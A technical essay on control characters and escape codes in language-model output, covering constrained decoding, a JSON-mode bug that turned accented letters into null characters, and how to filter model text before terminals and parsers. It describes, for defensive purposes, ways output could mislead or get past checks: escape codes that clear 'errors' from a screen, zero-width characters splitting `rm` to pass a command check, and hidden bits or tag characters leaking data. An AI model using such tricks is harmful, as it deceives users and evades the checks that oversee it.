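The simplest way to enforce a grammar is to draw a token, check it, and draw again if it is invalid. *LLGuidance*, by Moskal, Nori and colleagues, explains that this can be slow because the model can't start on the next token until the software has found a valid one, and in the worst case the software has to check the whole vocabulary. The LLGuidance program, developed at Microsoft Research, instead computes the mask for all tokens on the main processor while the model runs on the graphics card. The simple method would be fast enough for a control character that a model almost never writes, since the software would almost never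 have to draw twice.

To compute the mask quickly, LLGuidance arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same first bytes share a branch. In the small terminal vocabulary, the four ESC tokens form a single branch that runs from ESC to `ESC[`, `ESC[1` and `ESC[1m`. If the grammar doesn't allow ESC (byte 1B) next, the software skips the whole branch after one check. In tests on JSON formats, LLGuidance took an average of about 50 microseconds per mask.

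If such a program checks characters rather than bytes, it can fail on a token that contains only part of a character. Suppose a grammar allows the symbol ∀, which is split into the tokens E2 88 and 80, as in the earlier example. The program can't match E2 88 to anything in the grammar, so it may reject the token or crash. A program that checks bytes accepts E2 88 as the beginning of ∀ and then requires 80.

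Firestone and colleagues found this fault in two tools, Synchromesh and their own SynCode. They rebuilt SynCode to work on bytes and tested both versions on 100 tweets selected from three common emoji classes. The model had to answer each tweet with exactly one emoji.

| SynCode version | Checks | Crashes | Correct emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2.0 | Characters | 100% | 0% |
| 0.3.0 | Bytes | 0% | 62% |

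The new version produced an emoji every time, which is all the grammar can guarantee. The model still has to choose the right one, and it did so 62% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three equally common emoji. The test was small, but the previous version had failed every time.

LLGuidance works on bytes and, by default, allows only valid UTF-8. This prevents the model from generating a lone 9B byte, whatever the grammar.

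### The JSON rule on control characters

RFC 8259, the current JSON standard, bans all raw C0 controls from strings, including tabs and line feeds. They must be escaped as `\u` followed by four hexadecimal digits, though tabs and line feeds can also be written as `\t` and `\n`. Quotation marks and backslashes must also be escaped. Any other character can appear raw or escaped, so é can be written as itself or as `\u00e9`.

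DEL, the C1 controls, direction overrides and tag characters can all appear raw in JSON strings. In 2014 a PHP user filed a bug report because PHP left DEL and the C1 controls unescaped, and a reply quoted the grammar of the previous JSON standard, which explicitly allows this.

A correct JSON grammar therefore also blocks most of the dangerous single bytes. Once the model has opened a string, the grammar's mask excludes every token that contains ESC. Moskal and colleagues also exclude DEL, which the standard doesn't require. The page for llama.cpp's *GBNF Guide* records a change in March 2024 to keep control characters out of JSON strings, so the earlier grammar presumably allowed them.

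The protection covers only the raw form, because a grammar that follows the standard has to allow `\u001b`. It also leaves CSI (U+009B) available.

### How JSON mode turned é into a null character

Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, sometimes could not save text from OpenAI's models to its PostgreSQL database. The text was French, with null characters where accented letters should have been. In *OpenAI won't let you “escape” freely in JSON mode*, Xiao (2026) traced the problem to JSON mode, which forces a model's output to be valid JSON.

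Xiao asked GPT-4o, hosted on Azure, to write accented letters in escaped form. The prompt included the copyright sign, written as `\u00a9`, as an example. Xiao tested 17 letters in both upper and lower case, ten times each at every temperature, for 340 runs per temperature and 2,380 in total.

| Condition | Runs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without JSON mode | 2,380 | About 99.8% |
| With JSON mode | 2,380 | None |
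| With JSON mode and a field for reasoning first | 2,380 | None |

The five errors without JSON mode all came at very high temperatures, one at 1.7 and four at 2.0. With JSON mode, every run failed at every temperature. In the third condition, the model often wrote the right code in its reasoning and then a wrong one in the answer. For example, its reasoning gave U+00D4 for Ô, but its answer contained `\u0000d4`.

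According to Xiao, the mask is too strict. Once the model has written `\u00`, JSON mode seems to allow only digits that complete the code of a control character (00 to 1f, or 7f for DEL). The mask therefore blocks e9, which the model needs to write é. The model often writes 00 instead, completing `\u0000`, and then writes e9 as ordinary text. The result is valid JSON, which a parser turns into a null character followed by "e9".

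The other failures fit the same pattern.

| Intended letter | Correct escape | Model's output | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| À | `\u00c0` | `\u0000c0` | NUL, then "c0" |
| Æ | `\u00c6` | `\u0006c` | ACK (U+0006), then "c" |
| Ü | `\u00dc` | `\u001c` | U+001C alone |
| Ÿ | `\u0178` | `\u00178` | ETB (U+0017), then "8" |

The last row suggests a worse case. The Vietnamese letter ư has the escape `\u01b0`. If the model inserted an extra zero there too, the output would be `\u001b0`, which a parser turns into ESC followed by "0". Xiao tested letters from European languages only, so nobody has shown that this happens.

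The comparison within GPT-4o is the best evidence for this explanation because only JSON mode changed. Xiao also looked at the ten most likely tokens after `\u00` and found that all of them completed control characters. The failure occurred with every OpenAI model tested on Azure, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, and with two models on OpenAI's own service.

Xiao also ran part of the test on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, using vLLM on Giskard's own server, and found no such errors. A small Qwen model on vLLM had none either. The gpt-oss-20b tokeniser treats single letters as GPT-4o's does, so the tokeniser is probably not the cause.

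OpenAI had not confirmed the explanation when Xiao published it in June 2026. LLGuidance is a plausible source for the rule. Moskal's *Low-level Guidance (llguidance)* dates its introduction at OpenAI to 20 May 2025, for output that follows a JSON schema (a description of the required fields). According to a comment in the source code of derivre, the part of LLGuidance that matches text patterns, one option allows the `\u` form only for U+0000 to U+001F and U+007F, which is exactly the set Xiao inferred from the outputs.

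Restricting `\u` escapes to control characters is reasonable. A JSON string can contain é directly, so only control characters need the `\u` form, and output is easier to check if each character has only one spelling. The rule causes trouble when it is applied after the model has already started an escape. If the mask blocked `\u00` whenever the model was about to write an accented letter, the model could write the letter directly, but the software can't determine in advance which letter is coming.

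OpenAI's use of this option is still an inference. The simplified JSON grammar that Moskal and colleagues publish accepts any four digits after `\u`. The clean runs on vLLM don't settle the matter, because vLLM can use several constrained-decoding programs and Xiao doesn't name the one in the test. Running gpt-oss-20b with LLGuidance and this option enabled would be an easy way to find out.

When a prompt asks for escapes, the failure rate is 100%. In ordinary use, a model mostly writes é directly, which causes no problems. The risk rises when a prompt contains escapes for the model to imitate. This happens easily in Python because its standard JSON function escapes all non-ASCII characters by default. Xiao recommends turning this off with `ensure_ascii=False` and rejecting control characters in the parsed result.

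### Earlier reports from developers

Developers had described the same symptoms before Giskard's experiment. In the forum thread *GPT 4.1 Character Encoding Issues?*, users report `\u0000e4` for the German ä, `\u0000e5` for the Swedish å and `\u0000f1` for the Spanish ñ, all in output that had to follow a JSON format. One user's German text had `\u000c`, which a parser turns into a form feed, in place of the Ü in "Überwachung" (monitoring). Thomas sometimes had similar trouble with the Danish æ in GPT-4o.

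These reports are much weaker evidence than the experiment because the users did not run the same prompt with and without JSON mode, and people whose output was fine had no reason to post. The reports do show that the problem occurs in real applications, in several languages, without anyone asking for escapes.

The timing also complicates the LLGuidance explanation slightly. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and the first user in the thread noticed the errors when switching to it, perhaps before the change that Moskal dates to May. OpenAI may have used LLGuidance for some models before announcing it, or an earlier program may have had a similar rule.

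The user had the model write a draft, then sent it back for review, and found that a few wrong characters in the draft led to many more in the revision. This fits Xiao's account well, since a model that imitates the escapes in its prompt would behave this way.

Several users found that telling the model to write characters directly made the errors rarer but did not eliminate them. One team reported that using a small language model to repair damaged text fixed about 95% of cases, but the second model has to guess letters that the first could have written correctly.

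Someone replying in Thomas's thread suggests using `logit_bias` against token 7570, which stands for `\u`. This would often help, but other tokens can also produce `\u`. The model could write a backslash and then a token that starts with "u", and Moskal and colleagues mention a token for `\u00`.

A stricter grammar would be more reliable. According to its source code, derivre also has a setting that rules out the `\u` form. A model under that rule would have to write é directly, and it couldn't write a null character or an ESC in a JSON string, either raw or escaped. To block backspace and form feed as well, the grammar would also have to exclude their short escapes, `\b` and `\f`. A model could still write a doubled backslash followed by `u00e9`, as GPT-4o did in some of Xiao's runs, and the reader would see `\u00e9` instead of é.

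Using a JSON grammar to forbid escaped control characters may be the best use of constrained decoding against them, since a mask on raw bytes doesn't block an escape that a parser decodes later. It works only inside the JSON, and only if whoever runs the model can choose the grammar.

A report on *4.1 mini Model* describes a different error, in which quotation marks and plus signs came out as malformed codes such as `\x002B`. JSON has no `\x` escape, so Xiao's explanation does not obviously cover this error.

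### Gemini's `<ctrl46>`

Google's models have produced strings whose names suggest control characters, such as `<ctrl46>`. In June 2025, a developer asked a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the capital of France and required a structured answer. After more than a minute, the service returned an error containing the start of the answer, with `<ctrl46>` in place of the opening quotation mark. The developer's forum thread, *Unstable but reproducible constrained generation errors*, includes similar reports from other users, one of whom also saw `<ctrl95>`.

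The error disappeared when the developer stopped requiring structured output, but also after a change as small as capitalising the "h" in "What". Constrained decoding may therefore have contributed to the error, but the reports aren't enough to establish how.

`<ctrl46>` is probably the printed name of a special token. One user's response contained eight of these strings, and the service counted eight output tokens, so each string seems to be a single token. The number 46 is the code for a full stop in decimal and a capital F in hexadecimal, so it doesn't match a control character. A terminal would display the string as ordinary text, but a program that expects a quotation mark there will fail to read the answer.

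## What can a filter on the finished text catch, and what gets past it?

A filter on the finished text can stop every raw control character, no matter which model wrote it or how many tokens it took, because the filter runs after the software has joined the tokens. It works equally well on text from tools and files, but it can't stop a control character created after it runs, such as the ESC that a JSON parser produces from `\u001b`.

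### Deleting, replacing, encoding or rejecting

Suppose a coding agent prints "3 errors", then an ESC, the letter c and "All tests passed". A terminal treats ESC followed by c as a command to reset itself and clear the screen, so the user sees only the last message.

| Method | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| No filter | `All tests passed`, on an otherwise empty screen |
| Delete the ESC | `3 errorscAll tests passed` |
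| Delete the whole command | `3 errorsAll tests passed` |
| Replace the ESC with U+FFFD | `3 errors�cAll tests passed` |
| Encode the ESC visibly | `3 errors^[cAll tests passed` |
| Reject the output | An error message |

Every filter here prevents the trick, but a filter that deletes the whole command leaves almost no sign of it. In *RFC 9839*, a proposed internet standard on which characters text fields should accept, Bray and Hoffman recommend rejecting such text or replacing the unwanted characters. They call silently deleting malformed text a known security risk.

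The `^[` in the table is caret notation, which writes a control character as a caret plus the ASCII character 64 places later. ESC is number 27, so its caret is followed by number 91, the opening square bracket. The Unix command `cat -v` uses this notation. Rehberger, on Embrace The Red, recommends that programs that print model output encode control characters by default, with an option to turn the encoding off.

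Nobody can reliably reverse caret notation, because the original text may already have contained `^[`. The filter in GitHub's command-line library, which Debian's *sanitizer.go* reproduces, adds to the ambiguity by writing `^[` for both ESC and the C1 control CSI. A tool that must recover the original could instead write `\x1b` for ESC and double every existing backslash.

Rejection is the most disruptive method because the user loses a whole answer to one stray byte, and an outsider who can make a model write that byte can block answers repeatedly. Rejection suits short values that should never contain a control character, such as file names, because the program can ask the model for another. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a version for tag characters, in which Amazon's cloud service blocks a prompt or answer containing them instead of cleaning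 it. AWS advises developers to check that the rule doesn't also block harmless text.

### Why MITRE prefers a list of allowed characters

MITRE rates neutralising model output before it reaches a terminal as "High" in effectiveness, because text with only printable characters can't contain an escape code. MITRE objects to changing the vocabulary because a model might assemble a code from several tokens, but a filter on the finished text can still catch that code, since the ESC byte is the same however the model produced it. MITRE cites no measurements, but the argument holds without them as long as nothing decodes the text afterwards.

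MITRE's entry recommends an allowlist, which names the characters that may pass and treats all others as unwanted. A denylist names the unwanted characters, and MITRE warns that it will probably miss at least one, especially if the software around it changes. A denylist containing only ESC, for example, lets backspaces through.

A filter that allows only printable characters needs a definition of "printable". On dgl.cx, Leadbeater calls the C function `isprint()` the safest test for unknown text. But it checks one byte at a time, and é takes two bytes in UTF-8, so in C's default locale it would reject every accented letter and every word of Russian. Python's `isprintable` checks whole characters and accepts é. It also accepts variation selectors, which Unicode classes as marks, so a filter based on it protects a terminal but lets text hidden in those selectors into a chat window.

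Bray and Hoffman's strictest list, "Unicode Assignables", has a similar gap because it allows tag characters and text-direction overrides. It does exclude all the control characters except tab, line feed and carriage return, along with 2,114 code points that never represent characters. Bray and Hoffman meant the list as a minimum for data formats and refer developers who display text to stricter rules.

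A filter that allows white space can also let through misleading text. MITRE gives carriage return as an example of white space that a developer might allow, but advises developers to choose deliberately. In a terminal, "Delete all files" followed by a carriage return and "Update" appears as "Update all files", because "Update" overwrites "Delete". A program that prints to a terminal can convert Windows line endings to plain line feeds and encode any carriage return that remains.

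Git's developers have argued over how strict such a list should be. Git prints messages from the server it downloads from, so a hostile server can send escape codes to a user's terminal. In *Re*, a reply on Git's mailing list, Steinhardt (2026) reviews a short routine that keeps tabs and line feeds and shows other control characters in caret notation. The developers later planned to let colour codes through and to turn the filter on by default in Git 3.0.

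Git's maintainer, Hamano (2026), objected to this allowlist in *Re*, another reply on the mailing list. Hamano argues that people who need a code that isn't allowed will switch off the whole filter, which would leave them less safe. Hamano would rather have Git recognise the harmful codes and let the rest through.

That is a realistic worry for Git because some of its users already rely on unfiltered messages. It matters less for a new program that prints model output, since nobody depends on its escape codes yet. A list of harmful codes also needs updating whenever a terminal gains a feature. Before the iTerm2 flaw in 2026, few people would have thought to include that terminal's messages to remote machines.

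### Terminals that obey C1 controls

A filter that looks only for ESC (byte 1B) misses commands that begin with a C1 control. The editor VS Code uses the terminal component xterm.js, whose *Supported Terminal Sequences* lists 9B as equivalent to `ESC [` and 9D as equivalent to `ESC ]`. The 9D form can start a clickable link or set the window's title. Since xterm.js also accepts the bell character (07) as the end of such a command, a model could write a complete link without ESC.

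BASHing data 2 reported in 2025 that U+009A, a little-known C1 control, hid the next character in two Linux terminals, sakura and xfce4-terminal, although the character was still in the text. A model could put U+009A before a negative number to hide its minus sign.

In *Remove C1 support?*, a developer of GNOME's terminal software says they added support for C1 controls at one person's request and now think it was a mistake. The older terminal xterm deliberately ignores C1 controls in UTF-8 text, so hardly any program sends them. The developer adds that C1 support makes filtering harder, because a program has to know the text's encoding to recognise these controls. If it assumes the wrong encoding, a dangerous character can get through.

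Git's routine examines one byte at a time, so it can't distinguish the 9B in CSI from the 9B in the Russian Л. GitHub's filter decodes the UTF-8 first and then checks whole characters, so it can encode CSI and leave Л unchanged. It stops with an error if it finds an invalid byte. In Microsoft's .NET software, *ConsoleControlCharacterSanitizer.cs* escapes C0, DEL and C1 characters before a log message reaches the console.

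Leadbeater calls escaping only ESC a good compromise, but also advises against using terminals for untrusted data if they accept C1 controls. The developer of a command-line tool can't choose the user's terminal, so it is safer to filter both ESC and C1 controls. C1 controls have almost no legitimate use in UTF-8 text, so filtering them does little harm.

### Commands split between chunks

Chat software usually receives an answer in chunks while the model is still writing. A filter that looks for complete commands and checks each chunk separately can miss a command that is split between two chunks.

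| Chunk | Filter that looks for ESC followed by c | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| `3 errors`, then ESC | Finds nothing | Waits for the rest of the command |
| `cAll tests passed` | Finds nothing | Clears the screen |

A filter that checks each chunk separately can miss an escape sequence split between two chunks, because the terminal keeps its state after reading the ESC. A filter that encodes every ESC on its own avoids this problem, because a single byte can't be split. To catch anything longer, the filter has to hold back some text until the next chunk arrives. This applies to CSI, which takes two bytes in UTF-8, and to the escaped form `\u001b`, which takes six.

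GitHub's filter has a JSON setting in which it waits until it has six bytes or the text ends. It also holds back incomplete characters and records between chunks whether it has just passed an unpaired backslash. The delay is only a few bytes, so a user would not notice it.

The second half of a command can also come from the program itself. Suppose a model's answer ends with a lone ESC, and the program then prints the prompt `[Y/n]`. A terminal that follows the standard will read the ESC, the bracket and the Y as one command, and the user will see only `/n]`. A filter that removes only complete commands from the model's answer would leave the ESC in place.

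### How deletion can create a dangerous string

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Considerations* gives the example of a gateway that blocks the word "delete". An attacker sends "deXlete", where X is a code point that is not a character. The gateway lets it through, and a later program silently removes the X, leaving "delete". According to the Consortium's *Stabilized Technical Report*, nobody has maintained *Unicode Security Considerations* since 2014, and newer standards have replaced parts of it. Its warning is still current, since Bray and Hoffman repeat the advice against silent deletion.

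An AI agent can have the same weakness. Suppose a program checks the model's shell commands for `rm`, which deletes files, and a later step strips zero-width characters. If the model writes an `r`, a zero-width space and an `m`, the command will pass the check and the shell will receive `rm`. Stripping the characters before the check prevents this. Replacing them with a visible symbol would also work, because the symbol would keep the two letters apart.

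Deletion can even create the string that it was supposed to remove. Take a filter that deletes every ESC followed by c, and give it these four characters:

ESC · ESC · c · c

When the filter removes the middle two, the outer two join to form a new command to clear the screen.

AWS found this flaw in a widely suggested Java function for removing tag characters. Java stores any character above U+FFFF as two 16-bit halves, called surrogates. For example, it stores the tag character U+E0001 as the pair DB40 and DC01.

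| Stage | Stored values |
|---|---|
| Input | DB40 · DB40 · DC01 · DC01 |
| Java finds one tag character, in the middle | DB40 · (DB40 · DC01) · DC01 |
| After the function deletes it | DB40 · DC01, which is a new tag character |

AWS recommends repeating the deletion until the text stops changing. Its own version doesn't need the repetition, because it also deletes unpaired surrogates. Once those are gone, no new pair can form, so the second pass changes nothing.

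The code AWS published also deletes 2,048 rare Chinese characters, a side effect that the post does not mention. Surrogates run from U+D800 to U+DFFF, but the code tests for them using only the last four hexadecimal digits of each code point, so it also removes the characters from U+2D800 to U+2DFFF.

AWS wrote the function to clean prompts, but the problem can affect answers too. A model can't write a surrogate directly in valid UTF-8, though it can write the JSON escapes `\udb40\udb40\udc01\udc01`, which a Java program may turn into the input shown in the table. JavaScript, which most chat windows run on, stores text the same way Java does. AWS uses a single pass in Python, which doesn't combine surrogates like this.

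### Approving one file and opening another

Cleaning only the text on the screen can mislead someone who has to approve an action. MITRE's catalogue entry includes such a case, which GitHub's *Deno's deno_runtime vulnerable to interactive permission prompt spoofing via improper ANSI stripping* (2024) explains in full. Deno runs JavaScript and asks the user before a script may open a file. It removed escape sequences from the question but not from the file name it then used.

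| Stage | File name |
|---|---|
| The script's request | `/tmp/hello`, then ESC, then `[/../../etc/hosts` |
| What the user approved | `/tmp/hellotc/hosts` |
| What the script could open | `/etc/hosts` |

The filter treated everything from the ESC to the first letter, e, as one escape sequence and deleted it, which left the name of a harmless temporary file. But the operating system treats `..` as "go up one folder", so the two `..` cancelled out the folders before them and left `/etc/hosts`, a system file.

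NVD's *CVE-2024-27936* lists Deno versions from 1.32.1 up to the fix in 1.41.0 as vulnerable. Deno's developers introduced this vulnerability when they added the stripping to fix an earlier flaw in the same prompt.

A coding agent that asks permission to open a file can make the same mistake, although the earlier case involved no language model. The agent should first clean or reject the file name, then work out which file it refers to, and use that one result both in the question and to open the file. Making control characters visible only in the question would be a weaker fix, because the user would see an odd name and might become suspicious, but would still have to work out what the two `..` do.

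### Characters that appear after the filter has run

The most serious limit is that a later program can turn printable text into control characters. Suppose a model returns the status message from the start of this section as JSON:

`{"status": "3 errors\u001bcAll tests passed"}`

1. The model writes only printable ASCII.
2. A filter searches the output for control characters, finds none and passes the text on unchanged.
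3. The JSON parser replaces the six characters `\u001b` with the single byte 1B. The c stays, because the escape always has exactly four digits.
4. The program prints the message, and the terminal clears the screen.

If the filter ran between the third and fourth steps, it would find the byte 1B and replace it with `^[`. Let *x* be the model's output, *F* the filter and *D* the decoder. *F*(*x*) contains no control characters, but the terminal receives *D*(*F*(*x*)), which may contain some. Filtering after decoding gives *F*(*D*(*x*)), which can't contain any, whatever the decoder does.

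Many programs decode more than once. OpenAI's API, for example, returns the arguments of a tool call as a JSON document inside a string of another JSON document. The model's `\u001b` is then stored as `\\u001b`. The first parser turns this back into `\u001b`, which is still printable, and only the second parser produces an ESC. With *n* decoders, the safe order is

*F*(*D*_n( … *D*_1(*x*) … )),

so the filter has to come after the last one. MITRE gives the same advice for checking input, which is to decode it fully before validating it and never to decode it a second time afterwards.

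JSON is only one of many formats with escapes.

| The model writes | What decodes it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `\u001b` | A JSON parser | ESC |
| `%1B` | A program that decodes web addresses | ESC |
| `Gw==` | A base64 decoder | ESC |
| `&#x202E;` | A web page or Markdown viewer | Right-to-left override |
| `printf '\033c'` | A shell that runs the command | ESC followed by c |

Filtering the escaped forms in advance is possible but hard to do well. With its JSON setting on, GitHub's filter recognises 60 spellings from `\u0000` to `\u009f`. It misses `\b`, the short JSON spelling of backspace, so a parser can still produce a raw backspace from filtered text. It also changes some harmless text. If a user asks how to write ESC in JSON, the answer may contain `\\u001b`, which a parser decodes to the six characters `\u001b`. The filter turns `\\u001b` into a backslash followed by `^[`, and the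 explanation no longer makes sense.

Bray and Hoffman avoid this by applying their rules to the decoded data rather than to the way it is written in a file. Their example is a JSON document that contains a null character, a C1 control, half of a surrogate pair and a code point that is not a character, all written as escapes in printable ASCII. The document is still valid JSON, but the value inside it is not acceptable text under their strictest list, so escapes can't get around the restriction.

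The `printf` command in the last row is different because the control character never appears in the model's answer, even after decoding. When an agent runs the command, the shell produces the ESC and may send it directly to the terminal. Banning `printf` would not help much, since almost any programming language can output the same byte. The agent has to filter the command's output as well.

Each receiver therefore needs its own filter just before it gets the text. A terminal's filter should encode ESC and the C1 controls, while a PostgreSQL database's filter should remove or reject null characters after the JSON has been parsed. A developer can easily overlook a place that needs a filter. GitHub maintains the filter described above, yet OSV's *CVE-2026-45803* records that GitHub's command for viewing build logs printed escape codes unfiltered until version 2.92.0.

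If a filter replaces an ESC character with the text `\x1b` or `\u001b`, a later program may decode that text back into an ESC. Caret notation (`^[`) is safer in this respect because common decoders don't convert it.

### Harmful output with nothing to filter

Some dangerous output contains no control characters at any stage. For example, GitLab's *CVE-2025-9141* (August 2025) describes a flaw in vLLM that let users run their own code on the server through a model's tool calls.

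A model writes a tool call as text, and vLLM has to convert each argument into a number, a string or some other type. Its parser for the Qwen3-Coder model passed arguments of unknown type to Python's `eval()` function, which runs text as code. A Python expression that deletes a file can be written entirely in printable ASCII, so a filter that allowed only those characters would have let it through unchanged.

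OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026) rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10. An attacker needed an account on the server and had to get the model to use the malicious code as an argument. According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw*, the server was vulnerable only if its operator had enabled tool calling and selected this parser, and the argument's type was missing or unrecognised. Version 0.10.1.1 fixed the flaw, which had been present since 0.10.0.

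The parser had to stop running its input as code. A stricter character filter would have been the wrong fix, because legitimate arguments need the same brackets and quotation marks. The same applies to model output placed in a database query or a web page, where ordinary characters such as quotation marks and angle brackets can begin a command.

### What strict filters do to ordinary text

A filter can remove every control character except tab, line feed and carriage return with little loss. Deciding whether to remove invisible format characters is harder, because people use some of them every day.

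| Text | Character it needs | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| A family emoji made of a man, a woman and a girl | U+200D, the zero width joiner | Three separate people |
| The Persian *mikhāham* ("I want") | U+200C, the zero width non-joiner | The prefix joins the rest of the word, which is a spelling mistake |
| "C++" at the end of a Hebrew or Arabic sentence | U+200E, the left-to-right mark | "++C" |
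| A red heart emoji | U+FE0F, a variation selector | Often a plain black heart |

An allowlist based on Python's `isprintable` would remove the first three of these characters. That may be acceptable for an English-only log viewer, but in a chat assistant it would introduce spelling mistakes into almost every answer to Persian users.

A better filter checks the neighbouring characters. It can keep a joiner between two emoji or two Persian letters, and remove one between two English letters. It can keep a single variation selector after a character that uses one, but remove a longer run, since Unicode text never requires two in a row. It can keep tag characters if they complete a known flag. Most applications can remove the right-to-left override, because Arabic and Hebrew text normally displays correctly without it.

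These rules leave much less room for hidden messages, but still leave some. If a filter accepts an optional character, a model can encode one bit by including it or leaving it out. An attacker would need a long answer full of emoji to leak a login code this way, whereas tag characters can hide a whole code after one word.

A filter must also either allow or block colour codes in terminal output. Git's plan to allow them keeps useful highlighting, but colours can also hide text, as in the white-on-white attack on Claude Code. In xterm.js, code 8 in the same family of commands makes text invisible on any background. A filter could accept only the codes that make text bold, set one of the six colours from red to cyan, or return text to normal.

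For most programs it is simpler to encode every ESC in the model's text and add colours afterwards. The model can mark a heading or a warning in Markdown, and the program can choose the colour. The user still gets coloured output, and every escape code in it comes from the program's own source code.
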